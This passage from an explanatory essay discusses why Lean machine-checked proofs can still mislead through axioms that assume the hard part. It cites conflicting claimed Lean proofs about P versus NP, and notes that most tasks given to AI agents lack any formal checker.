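Readers also need to look at the axioms, which are statements the kernel accepts without proof. If an axiom assumes the hard part of a result, every later step can be valid and the result still unproved. The package *p_ne_np* in Reservoir, the public catalog of Lean software, claims a machine-verified proof that P is not equal to NP and states that it uses two axioms. *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (Arthanari, 2026) claims the opposite. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The two claims can't both be right, and the question remains open.

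Experts already rely on Lean certificates before reading the proofs. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof of a result that had been one of Yuen's favorite open problems since 2016. Yuen hadn't yet had time to study the proof but presumed it was correct, partly because there was "supposedly" a Lean version. That is a reasonable first guess, but the certificate is much stronger evidence once someone has checked it in Lean and read the formal statement it proves.

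Most work that people give agents has no such checker, because nobody can express the goal as a formal statement. A manager may want a clearer report or a fair reply to a complaint, and people can disagree about whether the agent delivered it. Developers can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but someone has to write the specification and update it whenever the program changes. For an ordinary website, that may take more work than finding and fixing the mistakes. A proof also can't establish facts about the outside world. It could show that a shop's software never sends two refund requests for one order, but not that the customer got the money.
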